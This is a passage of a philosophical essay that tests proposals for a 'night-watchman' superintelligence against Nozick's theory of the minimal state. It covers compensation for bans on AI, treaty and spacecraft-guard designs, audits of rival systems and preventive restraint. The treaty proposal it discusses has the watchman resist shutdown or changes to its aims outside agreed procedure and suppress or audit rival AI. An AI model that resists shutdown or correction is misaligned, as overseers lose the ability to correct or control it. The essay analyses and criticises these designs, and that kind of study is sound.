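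Nozick softens this for poor communities. If paying compensation would disadvantage the people who impose a restriction, they need to pay only until both sides are equally badly off. But Rabinowitz points out that Nozick doesn't say whether the normal situation is an average for the whole society, or whether it changes when many poor people arrive. Rabinowitz also asks what the agency owes people who were below the normal level before the ban.

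### Compensation for a ban on building AI

A protector allowed to forbid people from building a powerful AI system would have to answer the same questions. Applying Nozick's principle to such a ban goes beyond anything he wrote.

If a company expected to earn 50 billion from such a system, full compensation would be about 50 billion. Market compensation could be far higher, because frightened people might pay almost anything to stop the project. Under Nozick's principle, the company gets neither, because its owners and engineers can make a living in other ways, like the manufacturer who may not use his most dangerous process. A company that threatened to build the system only to be paid to stop would get nothing in any case. This seems right, since paying these amounts would reward people for planning dangerous projects.

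People who would have *used* the system are a harder case. If nobody has a powerful AI, lacking one doesn't put anyone below the normal situation. But suppose that after ten years most people depend on such systems for medicine and work, as they now depend on cars. Someone without access would then be in the epileptic's position. He wouldn't need permission to build his own, just as the epileptic doesn't need to drive if he can take taxis, but he would need access to someone else's at a price he could afford. If the protector had banned every other builder, it might be the only possible supplier, and its duty to compensate would require it to do much more than keep the peace.

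Poor countries would have the strongest claims. Suppose that a country could escape poverty only by building its own system. On Rabinowitz's reading, others could forbid this only if they paid the country enough to lift it out of poverty, or at least kept paying until they were as badly off as it was. Otherwise they would have to let the country go ahead, which is hard to accept if the system might kill people everywhere. A defender of the ban could reply that the catastrophe it might prevent makes it permissible even without payment, and that the payment would be a debt to settle afterwards. But this reply abandons Nozick's view that the payment is what makes the ban permissible.

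It is also unclear who should compensate the people the protector restrains. Nozick assigns this duty to the people who gain safety, but a ban on dangerous AI would make almost everyone safer, including many of the people it restrains. If the ban restrained everyone equally, people might owe each other very little. The protector would be the exception, since it would keep the kind of power it denied to others.

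Some people might want a powerful AI of their own as a defence against the protector. Nozick's agency compensates Ruth by protecting her against its clients, which replaces most of what she lost. A superintelligent protector could offer the same service, perhaps better than any human agency. But its promise to protect people from itself couldn't replace an independent means of resisting it.

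## What would a night-watchman superintelligence do?

Two recent proposals describe a night-watchman superintelligence in some detail, and both borrow the name from Nozick's minimal state. In one, the great powers would install a single system by treaty to keep the peace on Earth. In the other, every spacecraft that leaves to settle another star would carry such a system as a guard.

### A treaty to keep the peace

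*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, posted by an AI alignment researcher on the forum LessWrong in 2025, describes a scenario in which the United States and China are racing to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which people expect within a year or two. Engineers have largely solved alignment, so they can build AI systems they trust to pursue the intended aims. But a small group might still use AI to make a biological weapon, or a country that was falling behind might start a nuclear war. The leading powers therefore agree to build a system whose only job is to maintain world peace.

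Suppose this watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland. It tells Russia that the invasion will fail because the watchman is far more powerful. The researcher thinks it would then be rational for Russia to back off. If Russia didn't, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

The watchman would also prevent genocide and bioterrorism, but it would leave one-off murders and other small-scale crimes to national governments. To stay in control, it would either stop others from training comparable systems or audit those systems, and it would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims outside the agreed procedure. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely let others have more capable AI. The researcher adds three duties beyond keeping the peace. The watchman would stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early, prevent permanent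 regimes such as an AI-enforced dictatorship, and block "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion.

The powers would negotiate a document listing these duties, then check that the developers had trained the system on it and hadn't hidden a back door in the system. The researcher admits that this may be too much to expect, but thinks governments might at least come to mostly trust the process. The model is the US Constitution. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and representation, but they compromised because many possible deals were better for them than no union.

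The treaty would settle the disputes that people could foresee. For the rest, the researcher suggests a panel of humans, AIs, or humans with AI advisers, which would work like a court. The watchman could instead simulate such a panel, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. These methods could give very different answers. A court might ask what the signatories meant by "invasion", whereas a bargain weighted by power would tend to lead to an interpretation that favours the stronger side.

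Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers. The researcher doesn't want the rule to name any country, because the United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years. But a consensus rule gives every major power a veto, so a power that benefited from a bad clause could block its removal for as long as it remained a major power.

The researcher also suggests weaker versions for a world with less trust. One system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision was within the watchman's remit, and a third could carry it out. Or China's watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. Countries might later form a world government, which the watchman would allow if nobody coerced them into it.

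### A guard on every spacecraft

In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), dated 26 August, the problem is distance. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, as Forethought mentions in a note. Even if every settlement could easily defend itself against conquest, one settlement could still harm the rest in three ways:

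1. Settlers might race each other for resources and burn up a large share of them to make their probes faster.
2. A reckless or murderous civilisation might destroy everything around it. It could perhaps trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles.
3. A civilisation might create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. The defences that kept out conquerors would also keep out rescuers.

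Forethought thinks something like this is bound to happen because there would be so many settlements. If there were a million settled star systems in each of a billion galaxies, and each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand of them would. The argument works for racing and suffering, but Forethought concedes that vacuum decay may be physically impossible to trigger, in which case the number of settlements wouldn't matter.

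Forethought's solution is a universal code with three rules: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. Every probe that could win a race for space or threaten the universe would carry a superintelligent watchman, which would remain stronger than everyone else in the colony. The watchman would monitor industry and new AI systems, check how people used their computers, and allow probes to leave only if they carried a copy of it. Forethought thinks the watchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility, but hopes it wouldn't have to monitor every person.

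People could also ask the watchmen to enforce contracts between people in distant star systems. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources as Andy in the Andromeda galaxy wishes, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the deal for two million years before he finds out. A watchman in each galaxy could check that both were keeping their promises.

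Under the plan, the watchmen might collect taxes for scientific research, defence against aliens or shared moral purposes. Forethought would tolerate some tax evasion, but it wants surveillance against vacuum decay to be so robust that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. With the numbers above, each watchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in a thousand trillion.

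If every colony had an identical watchman, a single bug could affect them all. Using different designs would reduce this risk but increase the chance that at least one was flawed. If each of ten designs had an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, there would be almost no chance that all were flawed, but about a 10 percent chance that at least one was. Diversity therefore helps prevent every colony from having a faulty watchman, but it makes things worse if one rogue colony could destroy the rest.

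Under the plan, the watchmen could turn themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system, ideally after the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy.

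Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with this much surveillance. It expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precise remits, and says it would probably oppose the plan if people can't guarantee that the watchman enforces only the narrow code. But the plan also lets voters add prohibitions later, so proving that the watchman follows its code wouldn't guarantee that the code stays narrow.

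### Where the idea came from

Forethought took the idea from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had published a grim forecast the year before. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement on space governance mentions in passing that probes could carry a "nightwatchman ASI" to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Forethought traces the idea further back, to a forum comment by Avi Parrack and earlier thinking at Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute.

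Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered an idea very similar to the treaty proposal in 2022, under almost the same name, but the researcher who proposed the treaty learned this only after writing the proposal. Dalrymple's version is better documented, because *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his posts from August 2022. He wanted a "night watchman Singleton", a single dominant system that would give its citizens, possibly including AIs, a baseline of security and do nothing else. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would stop these AIs from going to war.

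Dalrymple proposed that the watchman should maximise the score of the worst-off citizen. A citizen's score would be zero if nobody violated his boundaries and he had baseline access to natural resources, and negative otherwise. Unlike Nozick's view, this guarantees people some resources as well as protection, and treats security as a goal instead of a side-constraint. Taken literally, the proposal would have the watchman violate one citizen's boundaries whenever doing so raised the lowest score.

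### Which duties would a minimal state have?

Neither proposal compares its list of duties with Nozick's item by item. The table does so for the main ones.

| Duty | Proposal | Does Nozick's minimal state have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop invasions | Treaty | Yes, to protect the people invaded |
| Stop mass killing | Both | Yes |
| Stop ordinary murder and theft | Neither | Yes |
| Enforce contracts | Probes, on request | Yes |
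| Stop or audit rival systems | Both | In part: it may stop enforcers it considers too risky |
| Compensate the people it restrains | Neither | Yes, if the ban disadvantages them |
| Block early claims to space | Treaty | Only if the claim wrongs someone |
| Prevent lock-in | Treaty | Only if someone uses force or fraud |
| Stop extortionate bargaining | Treaty | Yes for threats of violence, doubtful for others |
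| Limit wasteful racing | Probes | Only if racing takes what others own |
| Prevent astronomical suffering | Probes | Yes, if the victims have rights |
| Tax people for public goods | Probes, perhaps | No |

Unlike a minimal state, the treaty watchman leaves ordinary crime to others, but it has several duties that Nozick would not give to a state.

The case for blocking claims to space rests on an analogy. If England had signed a treaty in 1700 giving the other major powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way, the researcher thinks we should now reject it, because those powers didn't speak for everyone alive or yet to be born and didn't understand how much they were giving up. If Singapore made a similar deal today and launched probes to colonise its share, the watchman should stop the probes.

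In a related puzzle about property, Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own that plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. He also denies that anyone may acquire something if doing so leaves others worse off, as when one person takes the only waterhole in a desert. A minimal state could therefore refuse to recognise Singapore's claim. It is much less clear that the state could stop the probes, since landing on an empty planet crosses nobody's boundary.

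A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI* thinks this duty is unnecessary, because later generations would ignore an absurd claim. Spain and Portugal divided much of the world between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, and other countries almost entirely ignored it. But those countries could ignore it because they had ships and were willing to fight. A watchman that banned war might make an absurd claim much harder to ignore once someone had acted on it.

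Forethought's rule about property has a similar problem, because a watchman that enforces property rights has to start from some distribution of property. In the AI 2040 scenario, people receive claims to space and may sell them. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that rich people would buy up other people's galaxies, much as a few Russians gained control of state companies after the government gave ordinary citizens shares in them. The critic would forbid such sales, but Nozick would allow them if the sellers were entitled to what they sold.

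A minimal state protects people against force, so the duty to prevent lock-in is easy to defend when a dictator uses AI to hold down his subjects. It is harder to defend when people freely choose a permanent arrangement. Nozick thought a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, so he couldn't object to a choice just because it was irrevocable. A better reason for blocking lock-in is that it binds people who aren't born yet.

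To illustrate extortion, the researcher imagines American negotiators telling Muslim countries to sign a deal or see a flood of drawings of Muhammad. Making the drawings violates none of the rights that a minimal state protects, but Nozick's account of unproductive exchange offers some basis for limiting this threat. Like the author who has discovered a secret, the Americans could charge only for what they gave up, which is almost nothing. This doesn't help with ordinary hard bargaining because, as the same commenter points out, most negotiation uses leverage of some kind. A country that threatens to stop buying oil also wants to frighten the seller, yet it has every right to stop.

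Each extra duty also gives the watchman another reason to watch people. One commenter suggests having it enforce only a ban on weapons that can copy themselves, such as engineered viruses. Very broad searches might then be acceptable, because people could erase an AI inspector's memory of everything except its official report. Another commenter replies that nobody should take such a limit on trust, and that once the searches exist it will be tempting to use them for other purposes. A watchman that also had to detect extortion would need to listen to diplomats, and erasing its memories of weapons inspections wouldn't reassure them.

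### States in place of persons

The table lists invasion as something a minimal state would prevent, but the treaty watchman prevents it for a different reason. It mostly guards states and leaves them to guard the people inside them, whereas Nozick's protector guards people directly.

In a brief comparison in his third chapter, Nozick notes that many people accept that nations may not attack each other, and asks why individuals, acting through their government, may do to someone what no nation may do to another. He thinks the case against aggression is, if anything, stronger for individuals, because a nation, unlike a person, contains people whom outsiders might legitimately step in to defend. Nozick was using a rule about nations to support a rule about persons. The treaty proposal instead uses a rule about persons to support one about nations, so the difference he noticed becomes a serious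 problem.

One commenter asks whether the watchman would intervene, or at least let others intervene, if a state brutally oppressed its citizens or began a genocide against a regional minority that then tried to secede. The researcher lists genocide among the catastrophes to prevent, but the treaty leaves small-scale killing to the national police. Suppose those police murder two hundred dissidents a year on their government's orders. If a neighbouring country sent troops to rescue the dissidents, the watchman might treat this as an invasion and destroy the troops' weapons. If it also suppressed armed rebellion, the dissidents would be worse off than they are now, because their government would no longer have to fear foreign intervention or revolt.

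Nozick's theory doesn't set a number of killings by a state at which the watchman should step in, because the first victim has the same rights as the thousandth. The threshold could be lowered to a hundred deaths, or ten, but any number would have to be based on something else, such as what governments would be willing to sign.

The proposed exception for Taiwan also comes from this. The researcher would prefer the watchman to prevent a Chinese invasion, but thinks the treaty might have to permit one to get China to join, and calls this sad. The watchman would presumably still forbid Taiwan to build a superintelligence for its own defence. Taiwan would then be like someone in Nozick's ultraminimal state whom the monopolist disarms but doesn't protect, except that Taiwan couldn't buy protection at any price. Under the principle of compensation, the people who gained safety from the ban would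 owe Taiwan protection against invasion, which the exception denies it.

The comparison with the US Constitution shows the same problem. The compromise on the slave trade prevented Congress from banning it before 1808. The states got their union, and enslaved people, who had no say, suffered for it. A person who gives something up in a bargain bears the loss himself, but a state can impose a loss on some people so that others gain. Nozick's point about the separateness of persons therefore counts against treating a state as one large person.

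Even without an exception, the rule against invasion would be hard to apply. The commenter who raised genocide also asks what the watchman should do if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Whether this is law enforcement or a small invasion depends on whether Taiwan is part of China. A watchman that protected persons would instead have to decide whether the arrests wronged the people arrested. That would require a view about which laws are just, and the treaty is meant to avoid taking one.

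Dalrymple's watchman protects individual citizens, so it can object to a massacre in Taiwan without first deciding who owns the island. But *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, addressed to him under his online name, suggests that the boundaries he cares about belong mainly to humans, and perhaps also to nations and institutions. If both count, the watchman needs a rule for cases where it can protect a person only by crossing a nation's boundary. Nozick's remark suggests putting the person first. Governments would be much less likely to sign a treaty that did this, which is probably the best argument for the researcher's version.

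### A right to leave

In the last part of his book, which people discuss far less than the rest, Nozick gave his own account of how very different societies could live side by side under one protector. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Essential Scholars, 2023) explains that he thought people and their relationships were too complex for anyone to design the one ideal society, even if there were one. He proposed a framework in which people could form whatever communities they liked, as long as they didn't force anyone to join.

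Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you may imagine any world and fill it with people, but each of them may leave for a world of their own imagining. If you design a world in which everyone serves you, its inhabitants will leave. The worlds that last are those whose inhabitants can't imagine another lasting world they would prefer. Nozick calls a world that people may not leave an "east-berlin".

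In the real world, people can't create their neighbours by imagining them, so they have to look for a community or start one. Because its members chose to join and can leave, a community may have rules that a minimal state could not impose, such as banning certain books or sharing all income. Nozick identifies the framework around these communities with the minimal state. Its central authority would stop communities from invading each other, settle disputes they couldn't settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave.

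This authority does much the same job as the treaty watchman, except that it also protects the right to leave. That right connects the protection of communities with the protection of persons, because a community that mistreats its members may lose them. Without it, a protector that stops one community from invading another may only be helping a community hold its members captive.

The treaty proposal includes no right to leave. Forethought would let the inhabitants of a star system govern themselves however they wish, as long as they obey the universal code. A dissenter could leave if she had a ship and took a copy of the watchman with her, but the code's three rules wouldn't stop her rulers from refusing her a ship. *AI 2040* describes further rules against slavery and torture. It doesn't specify a right to leave, though one participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* suggests adding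 some kind of exit right.

Even a guaranteed freedom to leave a community might achieve little if a person's AI removes every doubt that could make them want to leave. Another participant worries that believers will tell their AI systems to keep them faithful to their religion, and that the practice will spread as people compete to look devout. Nozick saw a milder version of this problem with children. He thought they must somehow learn what other communities exist, but admitted that their parents' community might badly want them not to.

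Distance is a further obstacle. People on Earth can try out a commune and come home, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes giving people ten times more resources, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating this test before anyone leaves the solar system. This would also show whether people can really leave bad communities while travel is still fairly easy.

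Nobody could leave the watchman itself, since every colony would have one enforcing the same code. One critic of the treaty proposal worries that a global monopoly on force is alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and would prefer several watchmen with separate territories and free movement between them. This looks like the early stage of Nozick's story, when clients can still switch agencies. Some watchmen might allow more AI development than others, which the critic considers an advantage. That seems reasonable for dangers that stay within one territory, but an engineered plague or vacuum decay could spread beyond it, so the most permissive watchman would set the level of risk for everyone.

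### Bargaining without war

The possibility of war affects negotiations even when nobody fights, because each side knows roughly what it would get if talks failed. Negotiators call this fallback a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI* points out that if the watchman bans war, a lot depends on what replaces it as the last resort.

Suppose two countries both want an asteroid worth 100. The stronger one would win a war with 80 percent probability, and a war would cost each side 10. The stronger country can expect 70 from fighting and the weaker one 10. A peaceful deal saves the 20 that a war would cost, and if they share this equally, they end up with 80 and 20. Now suppose a watchman forbids war and lets neither country mine the asteroid without the other's agreement. Both then get nothing if talks fail, so an equal split of the gains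 gives them 50 each. If the watchman instead lets whoever arrives first keep the asteroid, the faster country may get all 100.

The stronger country would lose 30 under one rule and might gain 20 under the other, so it has good reason not to sign until it knows which rule will apply. The commenter thinks present property rights without war might be a reasonable fallback for territory on Earth. Nothing similar exists for unclaimed resources in space. The researcher hoped to leave such questions to a wiser future, but the commenter warns that governments might have to answer some of them before the watchman could exist.

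Another commenter doubts that governments fail to agree now because they lack the technology. Governments could already make strong commitments, for example by threatening nuclear retaliation against anyone who broke them, but they don't know what they want to commit to. Powerful states have also rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when some were available. The commenter does see a possible advantage in an enforcer that wouldn't exploit its position, for instance by using its surveillance for other purposes. That advantage depends on whether people could live safely under such power, which is a separate problem from getting governments to agree.

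A ban on war would also give states a stronger reason to compete by other means. One commenter imagines an American-controlled superintelligence using propaganda to disrupt Chinese culture, or a Chinese-controlled one doing the same to America. A minimal state punishes fraud, but mostly when someone lies to get another person's money or property. A campaign that turns citizens against each other need not take anything from them, and every statement in it may be true. If the watchman allowed such campaigns, a country could lose its political independence without being invaded. To forbid them, the watchman would have to decide which influence is legitimate, and the commenter fears that a slightly wrong answer could become permanent.

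## May the protector stop rivals from arising?

Both night-watchman proposals depend on a power that Nozick denies his own agency. The treaty watchman would either stop people from building comparable AI systems or audit those systems. Forethought's watchmen would make sure that every new superintelligence in a colony was either aligned to the watchman or unable to interfere with it. In his sixth chapter, Nozick says that a protector may not defend its clients by keeping everyone else weak.

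Nozick has to ask whether the dominant agency may stop rivals from arising, because his argument for the agency seems to allow it. The agency may stop Ruth from punishing its clients by her unreliable method because she endangers them. But a competing agency that outgrew the dominant one, or an alliance of several small agencies, would endanger them too. If danger is reason enough, the dominant agency could forbid people to join its competitors, forbid its own clients to leave, and limit how much power anyone else may acquire.

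The same reasoning would also count against the agency. As it grows, outsiders become less able to resist injustice by it or its clients, so an independent who foresaw this could forbid his neighbours to form an agency at all. A right of self-defence that broad would undermine the state Nozick uses it to justify. He needs a narrower right that covers the ban on Ruth's method but not a ban on rivals.

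### The state as the bad outcome of a game

Nozick begins with what two people would do if they had no moral scruples. Each can join a protective agency or stay out. If only one joins, she gets 10 and the other gets 0, because he has no good way to enforce his rights against her. If both join, each gets 5, and if neither joins, each gets *x*. In the table, *x* is 7 and Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob joins | Bob stays out |
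|---|---|---|
| **Ann joins** | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| **Ann stays out** | 0, 10 | 7, 7 |

If Bob joins, Ann gets 5 by joining and 0 by staying out. If he stays out, she gets 10 by joining and 7 by staying out. She does better by joining whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So both join and get 5 each, although they would have had 7 each if neither had joined. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which people who each choose what is best for themselves get a result that is worse for all of them. Nozick points out that the state would be the "unfortunate outcome" of this dilemma, whereas some theorists present the state as the way out of such dilemmas. If *x* were 3 instead of 7, both would be better off joining and there would be no dilemma.

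In Nozick's full table, Ann can join an agency and leave Bob free to choose any agency, or join and try to keep him out of every agency but hers. Obstructing him raises her payoff from 5 to 6 if he leaves her free, and from 4 to 5 if he is trying to obstruct her. If he joins no agency, it makes no difference. Since she never loses by obstructing him, an Ann without scruples will try to suppress Bob's protector, and he will try to suppress hers.

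Somebody might try to force them both to stay out, so that each got 7, but Nozick thinks that one person acting alone would be too weak to stop people who had combined. To have a real chance, the enforcer would have to combine with others too, which amounts to joining an agency. A superintelligent watchman would have the same problem if people preferred a world without superintelligence, because its own existence would rule that world out. *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, comes closer to that world, because the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But Axios reports that AI Futures Project thinks people can only slow the technology down, not prevent it.

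The game also changes if building the system endangers the builder, a case Nozick doesn't consider. Suppose two countries can each build a superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of disaster if one builds and a 20 percent chance if both do. A disaster counts as −100 for both countries. If the other country stays out, building gives an expected −1 and staying out gives 7. If the other country builds, building gives an expected −16 and staying out gives −10. Staying out is now better in both cases, so the dilemma disappears, but it returns for any government that thinks the danger is negligible. The rivals that a watchman would have to suppress may therefore be mostly those who disagree with its builders about the risk.

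Nozick next asks whether morality would restrain Ann. One might say she must allow Bob to do whatever she does herself. She could reply that she knows she won't abuse a dominant position, but can't know the same about Bob. Nozick takes the reply seriously but distrusts it. He recalls Lord Acton, the historian who warned that power corrupts, and wonders whether any of us can be confident about our own intentions. He then gives up on the game and looks for something wrong with the act of suppressing a rival.

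### The device and the army

Nozick draws on a common view about war. A country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack once its forces are ready. It may not start a war just because its neighbour is getting stronger and might attack one day.

Nozick uses an example with equal probabilities to show that the difference is not only one of probability. Suppose neutral experts think there is a 20 percent chance that your neighbour's growing army will attack you within ten years. Now suppose the neighbour has instead built a device that has a 20 percent chance of conquering you and will otherwise do nothing. The countdown has started, and the device will go off within a week. Nozick thinks you may attack to stop the device, but not to stop the army from growing. He would even allow force against a neighbour spinning a roulette wheel with a 0.025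 chance of inflicting the damage of war on you.

Nozick distinguishes the two cases by whether the harm depends on a further wrong decision. Once the countdown is running, the harm will happen even if the neighbour does nothing more, but the army will harm you only if its leaders later make a wrong decision. He concludes that we may prohibit wrong decisions and the acts that carry them out, as well as dangerous acts that can cause harm without a further wrong decision. We may not prohibit an act merely because it makes the person more likely to choose wrongly later. He also mentions stricter principles, one of which would let us prohibit only the last wrong decision that the harm requires, and another only the passing of the last clear point at which that decision can be reversed. Any of these principles would protect someone who joins another agency.

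This is how Nozick separates Ruth from a rival agency. When Ruth locks up a suspect on poor evidence, she may already be locking up an innocent man, whereas a rival agency that hires fifty guards hurts nobody until it makes a further bad decision, such as sending them to the wrong house. Warren accuses Nozick of blurring a line close to this one, between starting an aggressive act and merely raising the chance of one, but Nozick draws it quite firmly when the question is who may become powerful.

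One objection is that by the time the rival decides to attack, it may be too strong to stop. Nozick accepts that this could happen but still thinks others may not interfere, as long as the rival has good reasons for growing and hasn't committed itself to any wrong. He doesn't offer a theory of why this distinction matters so much, and its results can be hard to accept. His experts' estimates for the army run as high as 50 percent, so a country might have to tolerate an even chance of conquest by an army, yet be free to act against a one-in-forty chance from a wheel.

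McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, agrees that probability alone can't settle the matter, since even a man already attacking you may repent or collapse with a kidney stone. He instead asks what the target has done to become *liable* to force, meaning that force would not wrong him. In one of his examples, you will soon be temporarily paralysed, and an enemy has written a detailed plan in his diary to kill you in hospital. The police don't believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him first. Nozick's principle might allow this too, since the enemy has already decided to do wrong and is acting on that decision.

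McMahan's account also gives a partial answer to the worry about waiting too long. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor shortly before it was due to become active. An attack after that point would have released radioactive material. Iraq was officially still at war with Israel, and an official newspaper in Baghdad had written that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the raid was legitimate prevention, partly because he believes it caused no casualties. In fact, it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. His case also depends on evidence of hostile plans, so it would be much weaker against a country that had built a reactor but shown no sign of wanting a bomb.

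Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, instead calls a war preemptive rather than preventive if the unjustified rights violation it forestalls is certain, however far off. By that test, an attack on the spinning wheel would seem to be preventive, because most spins are harmless. Nozick's principle is more permissive about attacking machines like this and stricter about attacking people who haven't yet decided what to do.

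### Restraining people who have done nothing yet

Nozick applies the principle to what he calls *preventive restraint*, any restriction on people meant to reduce the risk that they will violate others' rights. Locking someone up because of a prediction is the extreme case, but he also includes curfews, weekly reports to an official and gun control. The ban on Ruth's private punishments is preventive too, so he can't reject all such restraints on the ground that the restrained person might have done no harm. He rejects those where the danger depends on a wrong decision that the person hasn't made.

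As a possible exception, Nozick allows that restraining some people may be legitimate if we regard them as incapable of deciding, "merely as mechanisms now set into operation". This view is ugly when applied to people but fairly natural for machines.

Anyone who restrains people preventively must compensate them, and Nozick thinks this would be very expensive. A detention centre for people who are only predicted to be dangerous might need resort hotels and sports facilities inside its fence. The public could charge the inmates no more than their usual rent and food bills, and nothing if they lost their incomes. If outsiders tried to get in, that would show the centre was more luxurious than compensation required. Nozick describes such centres to make people who favour preventive detention consider what they would have to pay for, not to propose building them.

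McMahan reaches a similar conclusion about a five-year-old whose genes give him a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer. We might be permitted to keep him away from others for life, as we quarantine someone with a disease. But he has done nothing to lose his rights, so isolating him would wrong him, and we would owe him a life as normal and happy as we could make it.

Nozick suggests a cheaper method for cases where only the total danger matters. The public could pay some of the dangerous people to accept restraint, and since it wouldn't need all of them, they would have to compete on price. Suppose twenty laboratories each create an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, for a total chance of about 18 percent. If people will accept 5 percent, the public can pay the fifteen laboratories that ask for the least to stop and let the other five continue.

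In an endnote that bears directly on the treaty, Nozick imagines that nation A forbids nation B to arm, absorbs it, and claims that protecting B's citizens compensates them for the ban. He calls this aggression, and leaves it "as an exercise for the reader" to say why the principle of compensation doesn't excuse it. A likely answer is that B's arming would harm nobody unless someone later made a wrong decision, so A had no right to forbid it. Compensation makes a ban permissible only when the danger is of a kind that people may ban. If so, a watchman couldn't justify disarming a peaceful country by promising to protect it. Nozick wonders in a footnote whether *full* compensation would make a difference to preventive restraint, but doesn't answer.

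### Is a rival AI more like an agency or a device?

Nozick's examples include armies and weapons but no machine that acts on its own aims, so one has to extend his principle to decide whether the watchman may suppress other AI systems.

Building a rival system is in many ways like joining another agency. A company may want one for medical research, and a country may want one for its own defence. If the system does only what its owners tell it, nobody gets hurt until an owner gives a wrongful order. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power such systems give, along with the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, rather than a rogue superintelligence. If he is right, much of the harm would depend on how people later chose to use that power, and Nozick's principle would protect the builder.

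Nozick's principle, as he first states it, would protect even a builder whose product was very useful to criminals. It allows someone to publish the plans of banks' alarm systems, because the harm depends on somebody else's choice to rob a bank. This is tolerable for bank robberies, but it is much harder to accept if the published system would help a handful of people make a plague, one of the dangers that led the researcher to propose a treaty.

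An autonomous system is more like the device. If it acts on its own aims after release, it could do terrible harm without any further decision by its builder. Nozick asks whether "the thrust toward wrong" has already been made and is out of the person's hands, as it would be here. If the risk is high enough, others may stop the release even if the builder means well, since someone who spins the wheel, with its small chance of war, may also mean well.

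Nozick's principle concerns decisions that the restrained person has yet to make. A builder whose system will decide for itself whether to attack has none left, so the builder can't count the system's choice as the further decision that Nozick requires. Nozick also denies that one agent's guilt reduces another's, writing that responsibility "is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". The system's ability to choose would help the system more than its builder. If the system could choose freely and had rights, it could claim the same protection as a growing army, because it had become strong without deciding to do wrong.

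The comparison with the device also applies to the watchman. Its builders would be switching on the most powerful autonomous system in the world, and if they had made a mistake, it could harm everyone without any further decision by them. Other people would therefore have the same reason to stop its release as it would have to stop the release of their systems. McMahan makes a related point about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American government argued that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and was making threats, and critics replied that the same was true of the United States. Similarly, if the watchman suppressed other systems because they could overpower people, its reason would apply first of all to itself.

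The protector could hold governments to a treaty in which they had promised not to build rivals, because even a minimal state enforces contracts. The difficult cases are countries that never signed and people whose governments signed for them.

### An audited system, an unaudited one and a shield

Suppose a company that has signed nothing opens its system to the watchman's inspectors. They find that it does only what its users ask and that its operators can shut it down. Under Nozick's principle, the watchman must then let the company go ahead, even though its owners might misuse the system later.

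Audits make mistakes. Suppose that 2 percent of proposed systems are dangerous, and that an audit catches 95 percent of them but also fails 10 percent of the safe ones. About one in nine hundred of the systems that pass would then be dangerous, while about five in six of those that fail would be harmless. The watchman would still have good reason to hold back the failed systems for a second look, since a one-in-six chance of disaster is far above the odds on Nozick's wheel. But if it banned them permanently, most of the people it stopped would have endangered nobody.

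The audit's criterion matters at least as much as its accuracy. An inspector could ask whether a system might harm people without a further human decision, which is the kind of danger Nozick lets us prohibit. Forethought's condition is broader, because a system fails if it can interfere with the watchman and isn't aligned to the watchman. Even a peaceful system could fail. Stopping it would be like forbidding people to join a competing agency because the agency might become too strong to control.

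If the company refuses any inspection, it resembles Clara, the independent who has a reliable method but won't let the agency supervise her. Refusing isn't dangerous in itself, but the company might release something that nobody can recall. The watchman would have a good case for forbidding the *release* until it knew more.

Whether the watchman may also stop the company from training the system depends on how well the company can contain it. If the system could copy itself onto other computers during training, starting the training may be the last decision anyone gets to make, and others could step in at that point under even the strictest of Nozick's principles. If the containment is sound, the company still has to decide whether to release the system, and the watchman would have to wait. The watchman therefore has a reason to inspect the containment before demanding to see everything else.

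A narrow inspection might also be easier to accept. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe automated monitors that reveal nothing to humans unless they detect something on a list agreed in advance. They mention ThinThread, an early experiment at the US National Security Agency, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections.

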